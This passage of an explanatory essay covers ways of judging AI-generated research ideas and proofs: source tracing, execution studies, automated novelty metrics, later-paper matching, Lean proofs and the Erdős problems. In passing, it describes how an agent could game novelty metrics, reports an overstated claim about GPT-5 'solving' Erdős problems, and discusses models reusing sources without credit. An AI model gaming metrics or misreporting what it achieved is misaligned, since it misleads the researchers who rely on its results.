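A match between an AI-generated method and an earlier one doesn't show how the model arrived at it. The model may have learned the method in training, read it in a paper the system retrieved, or come up with it independently. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) argues that users can't tell a synthesis from a paraphrase of one source, because they can't inspect the training data. The paper calls the result "automated plagiarism", whatever the user intended.

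There is good evidence that models can also closely match a paper's idea without copying it. Liu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 generate 3,000 proposals from 30 published papers. Another model judged that 407 of them, about 14%, contained a contribution that was absent from the related earlier papers but appeared in papers published after March 2026. Sonnet's training data ended in January 2026, so it could hardly have copied those papers, although some of the ideas may have been obvious next steps.

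Gupta and Pruthi's experts could have provided a similar check. Their instructions were to record close matches published after April 2024, the training cutoff of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, separately from the scores. The rate of these matches would roughly indicate how often the model rediscovers methods. The system's search records could also show whether it had retrieved the source before writing the proposal.

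A method that is already in the literature is not new, whether the model borrowed it or rediscovered it. The difference therefore matters much less for deciding whether the proposal contributes anything than for deciding whether anyone did something wrong. In either case, the researchers should cite the earlier paper and claim only what they have added.

### How to carry out a source-tracing review

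Reviewers judging the "Semantic Resonance" proposal gave it three respectable novelty scores, but an expert asked to find its source gave it the highest similarity score. The instructions affect what experts find, though they were not the only difference here, since Gupta and Pruthi's experts often spent over an hour on a document and had only one question to answer. Still, an expert asked to find a source has a reason to keep searching when no earlier paper comes to mind, whereas a reviewer rating novelty can stop there.

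The two studies and the later search tests suggest a procedure for reviewing a proposal:

1. **State the method without its names.** The "Semantic Resonance" proposal becomes "sample several answers, compare every pair, link them in a graph weighted by agreement, and use the graph's structure to estimate uncertainty". If the reviewer can't write such a description, the proposal is probably too vague to assess.
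2. **Search for each step.** The reviewer searches for each step separately, using several terms that other fields might use for it, and then looks for papers that turn up repeatedly. Distinctive numbers are worth searching for too. The reviewer should record the queries and the latest publication date covered, so that others can judge how thorough an unsuccessful search was.
3. **Map the steps.** A table like the one above puts each step next to its closest match and lists the differences. It should include steps without a match, since they may be the actual contribution. Several sources may each account for one step, in which case the reviewer has to judge whether combining them was more than routine.
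4. **Ask the authors of the source.** They know their method best, though they may have an interest in claiming credit. A neutral question, such as which steps are the same and which are different, is better than asking them to confirm plagiarism.

A study that uses this procedure to estimate the rate of copying should also include human proposals, hide the origin of every document, and send some of the low-scoring matches to the source authors. Without those precautions, it can show that a particular proposal has an earlier source, but not that AI systems copy more often than people do.

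## Testing research by execution, proof and use

To find out whether a new proposal is any good, someone has to carry out the idea, prove the theorem or wait to see whether other people use the result. These tests measure what research achieves, much as training comparisons do for rewritten data. A search of earlier work or blind scores of written ideas cannot show whether a proposal is good.

### Carrying out the ideas

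Si and colleagues had 43 researchers each carry out one idea from the earlier comparison of human and AI proposals. People had written 19 of the ideas, and the Claude-based system had generated 24. The researchers named their preferred topics and were randomly assigned an idea on one of them, without knowing whether a person or the AI had written it. They had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and spent about 100 hours each on average. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. Then 58 experts, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, reviewed the papers and the code.

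The table compares these scores, out of 10, with the scores that the same ideas had received as written proposals.

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

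The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas started ahead on every measure and ended behind on every measure, but with only 43 projects, the final differences could be due to chance. Some of these differences become significant if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate observation, but that overstates the evidence because each project had four or five reviews. The study is good evidence that the AI proposals looked better on paper than they turned out to be, and weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

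Reviewers of a written proposal have to guess whether it will work, and some simply assumed it would. Once a researcher had tested an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks", a reviewer could see that it did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. The finished experiments also revealed missing comparisons and high computing costs. In six projects, all based on AI ideas, the researchers used automatic ratings instead of the planned human evaluation to save time and money. Leaving out those six didn't change the conclusions.

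The one-point fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because running an experiment doesn't change what earlier papers contain. Reviewers may have recognised a familiar method more easily when they saw it working, or they may have given disappointing work lower scores on every measure. The scores don't show which explanation is right.

All the ideas were about prompting language models, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model, so the results may not apply to other fields or newer systems. Of the 66 researchers who signed up, 23 didn't finish, nearly all for personal reasons. Researchers with AI ideas also spent less time on them, averaging 94 hours compared with 113 for the other group. Reviewers rated code quality and faithfulness to the proposal about the same in both groups, so careless work probably doesn't explain the result.

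Executing a research idea also doesn't show where it came from. A copied method, like the one in the "Semantic Resonance" proposal, may work well, so good results wouldn't reveal the copying.

### Counting value and novelty separately

Testing takes far less effort when a computer can run the experiment. *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on autoresearch, a project by AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In each round of autoresearch, an AI agent proposes a change to a program that trains a small language model. The program runs with a fixed amount of computing, and the change stays if the new model predicts unseen text better. Each agent had 100 rounds.

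A quality gate combines quality and novelty in one reward, but Zhao and colleagues measured them separately. They measured quality as the share of changes that were kept because they improved the program. They had two main measures of novelty. Exact matching counts a change as new unless an earlier one set the same variables to the same values. Variable-level matching counts it as new only if no earlier change altered the same variable or combination of variables.

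Suppose an agent adjusts the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters, and the batch size, the number of examples per step:

| Round | Proposed change | Exact matching | Variable-level matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learning rate to 0.02 | New | New |
| 2 | Learning rate to 0.03 | New | Repeat |
| 3 | Learning rate to 0.025 | New | Repeat |
| 4 | Batch size to 64 | New | New |
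| 5 | Learning rate to 0.02 | Repeat | Repeat |

This agent's novelty is 80% under exact matching but 40% under variable-level matching. It could score 100% on exact matching indefinitely by trying 0.0251, 0.0252 and so on.

The six models differed much more on variable-level novelty than on the other two measures:

| Model | Changes kept | New by exact matching | New by variable |
|---|---|---|---|
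| GPT-5.5 | 28% | 96% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24% | 91% | 40% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 24% | 96% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23% | 84% | 31% |
| GLM-5.2 | 23% | 90% | 39% |
| Kimi K3 | 22% | 96% | 48% |

GPT-5.5 tied for first on exact matching and came last on variable-level matching. In 64 of its 100 rounds, it changed the same settings as in the round before. It also had the highest share of successful changes, though the gains from fine adjustment tended to be small. Across all six models, successful changes to a new variable or combination improved the program about three times as much, on average, as those that only tried a new value. Proposals new at the variable level made up 37% of the total but produced 63% of the improvement.

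Part of that advantage may come from timing. The first change to a setting can produce an easy gain, and most of the models tried more new settings early, when the program was easier to improve. Models with higher variable-level novelty also tended to finish with better programs (correlation 0.79), but with only six models, this could be chance. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether making a model explore more widely would improve its results.

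An agent could also exploit the variable-level measure, because changing two old settings together counts as new. Ten settings can be changed in 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 combinations.

Both measures compare a proposal only with the agent's own earlier proposals. To measure novelty relative to outside work, the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning attributed the idea to a specific source. The four models whose reasoning was available scored between 85% and 94%. This check measures acknowledgement more than originality, because a model that borrows an idea without mentioning the source gets full credit.

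### Scoring ideas by later papers

No program can score most research ideas within minutes. In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) proposes waiting to see whether other researchers publish something similar. Jiang had the language model Llama 3.3 generate 200 ideas about AI. For half, the model started from an existing paper and could search work published before June 2023, while for the rest it got only a topic. Jiang then compared each idea with 27,589 papers from the following 30 months.

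A paper matches an idea if it is among the 20 closest and their embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.96. Each paper has an impact score:

impact = 0.6 × citations + 0.4 × venue

The citation count is scaled so that the most-cited paper gets 1. The venue term is 1 for a paper at one of seven leading conferences and 0 otherwise. An idea's score is the impact of its highest-scoring match, or 0 if it has none. The venue often matters much more than the citations. With a scaled citation count of 0.05, a match at a leading conference has an impact of 0.43, and one published elsewhere has an impact of 0.03.

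The search-based ideas had an average HindSight score of 0.297, compared with 0.119 for ideas generated without a search. A language model used as a judge rated the two groups almost equally for overall quality, and rated the second group as more novel. Among the search-based ideas, those the judge rated more novel tended to get lower HindSight scores (a correlation of −0.29). Jiang concludes that such judges overvalue ideas that merely sound original. The judge gave 8 out of 10 to one proposal, for a game-theoretic framework for aligning groups of AI agents, but the proposal matched no later paper.

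But the judge may have been partly right. HindSight doesn't compare ideas with papers from before June 2023, so a restatement of an old method could score well by matching later papers that built on that method. An unoriginal idea in a busy field also has more later papers to match.

The dates are also a problem, because Llama's training data ran until December 2023, six months into the period it was supposed to predict. Jiang treats those six months as a safety margin, but the test would be safe only if the training data ended before the period began. One of the successful ideas matched IP-Adapter, an image-generation method released in August 2023, which could already have been in the training data.

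Even in a well-dated version of the test, an idea proposed in December 2026 would not get its final score until June 2029. Jiang acknowledges that a good idea scores zero if nobody pursues it in time, and that the method may undervalue work that opens a new direction. Scores also depend on luck, since timing, publicity and who else is working on the subject all affect citations. The paper that matched one idea had 1,397 citations, while another idea's match had 53. Other people wrote those papers, so a high score means that an idea anticipated influential work, even if the idea itself influenced nobody.

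### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can check whether a result is correct. A person or an AI system writes the statement and its proof in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean, which then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. In November 2026, AI systems used this method to answer two questions that specialists had worked on for decades.

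One concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, or matrix. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d),

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For an n × n matrix, the formulas for the determinant and the permanent both combine n! products (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut whose number of operations grows only as a fixed power of n. In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no calculation built from additions and multiplications could compute the permanent with such slow growth in operations, which is known as the VP ≠ VNP conjecture.

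Anthropic released an AI-written proof on November 23, 2026, and OpenAI released another later that day. Anthropic's proof shows that for large n the calculation needs at least

2^(c × (log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c × (log n)^(1/3))

operations, where c is a positive constant and the logarithm is to base 2. The exponent on the right keeps growing with n, so the number of operations eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. The result holds for ordinary numbers and for nearly all other number systems of this kind.

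The question was undoubtedly open, and it had its own research programme, Geometric Complexity Theory, which aimed to separate the permanent from the determinant. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow calls the proof the year's most important result in the field so far. He adds that it doesn't bring us within reach of solving the more famous P versus NP problem, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

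Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's proofs both come with Lean versions. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of Anthropic's 4/3. A proof checker would accept both proofs, but only the release dates show that Anthropic had already settled the conjecture when OpenAI's proof appeared.

The other question was how fast two n × n matrices can be multiplied. A method's exponent is the power of n at which its number of operations grows for large n, and the exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest that any method can reach. The method taught in schools has an exponent of 3. Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* how researchers lowered the best known exponent to 2.81 in 1969 and to about 2.371 by 2024. Many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2.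 In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and on November 24 it released a proof that no method can do better. With the new method, doubling n multiplies the number of operations by about 2^2.25 ≈ 4.8, compared with 8 for the school method.

Earlier lower bounds had shown only that the work must be at least a constant times n², so the exponent could still have been 2. Bill Gasarch, Fortnow's co-blogger, had thought 2.25 might be the best possible value. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Gasarch admits he had never considered that anyone would prove it.

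Other researchers had already begun to use the October result. According to Maier, Rafael Pass found an independent proof, and another team extended the result from the complex numbers to every field, a general type of number system. Shpilka (2026) explained the method and wrote out an algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. All this work, done within about two months, is better evidence of a contribution than a citation count because it shows that these researchers learned something they could build on.

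A proof checker certifies only the exact statement it is given. In the November paper on matrix multiplication, the main theorem allows division, but the Lean version covers only addition, subtraction and multiplication. An older theorem shows that removing division doesn't change the exponent over infinite fields, so the difference is minor. But someone had to notice the difference and know the older theorem to judge that.

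The value of formal checking is clearest in results that lack it. OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, and the company later withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean version, because of a sign error. The release also reflects only the successful attempts. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that the AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received, which implies that it attempted more than 3,700.

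### The Erdős problems

A correct proof may still answer a question that someone else settled long ago. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists on a website. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved ones. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*, the model had found existing solutions in the literature. Bloom called the announcement a "dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" on the site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem.

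The searches were still useful because they told Bloom and the site's users about existing answers they had missed. Scientific American later reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems to "solved", mostly through literature searches. The mistake was to treat one website as a complete record of what mathematicians knew. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) more carefully separates rediscoveries, literature searches and new results into different chapters.

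In a larger test, reported in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind research agent on the 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open in December 2025. People then checked the answers that the agent's own checker marked as possibly correct.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Possibly correct, according to the agent's checker | 212 |
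| Clear enough for people to grade | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |
| No earlier solution found | 5 |

Fifty of the 63 correct answers were worthless because they solved a misread or badly worded version of the problem, often a trivial one. The other 13 were meaningful, but eight of them were already in the literature. The agent had found five of those eight in the literature and rediscovered the other three. One rediscovered answer was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors apparently didn't know they had solved an Erdős problem.

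Deciding whether the answers were new and met Erdős's intention took longer than any other step. At one point the team counted nine new solutions, but further searching and outside experts reduced the number to five, which the team regards as an upper limit. Its experts also thought that none of the five was worth a research paper by itself, so a result can be true and new and still contribute little.

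As Feng and colleagues point out, formal proof can't show whether a result is already in the literature or whether the statement proved is the one Erdős meant. It also can't show whose argument a proof uses. *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* (Vidmar, 2026) reports that two mathematicians recognised their own uncited arguments in machine-checked proofs that OpenAI released that August. If they are right, parts of the proofs are not new, though the theorems may be.

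A solution to a famous problem is less likely to be a rediscovery. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that a model had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The announcement quotes a 2005 reference book that calls this possibly the best-known problem in its field. An earlier published answer to it, or to VP versus VNP, would have been very hard to overlook. Finding out whether an obscure problem has already been solved takes a deliberate search.

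*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) combines such a record with a proof checker. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026 for their interest and difficulty, and an AI system has to settle them in Lean. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3%. The record was soon out of date, because OpenAI's October release solved many of the problems. Epoch AI, which reports this on the benchmark's web page (*FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026), adds that later models may train on published solutions.

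### Cost, delay and remaining failures

The tests differ greatly in cost. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, so 100 hours of work cost about $2,600. Four reviews at $50 each bring the total to about $2,800 per idea, not counting computing.

| Test | Main cost | Delay | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers carry out the idea | About $2,800 per idea, plus computing | Up to three months, plus reviews | The method may be old, and the scores are still opinions |
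| A program tests each change | One training run per change | The length of the run | The change may be old or too small to matter |
| Comparison with later papers | Little beyond collecting the papers | 30 months in HindSight | Good ideas may score zero, and old ones may score well |
| Formal proof | Finding the proof and writing it in Lean | Short once the formal proof exists | The answer may be known, or the statement may not be the intended one |
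| Search of earlier work | Experts' time | Hours or longer, with no clear end | The search may miss the source |

When people have to carry out an idea, it makes sense to search for earlier versions of it first. If a search takes two hours and execution takes 100, searching saves time on average if it finds that more than 2% of the ideas are copies. Gupta and Pruthi confirmed copying in 24% of the documents they examined, although the sample was small and consisted of older AI-generated documents.

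In mathematics, it can be better to check correctness before novelty. Feng and colleagues' agent and graders eliminated more than 90% of the 700 problems before experts began the slow work of checking whether the remaining answers were new.
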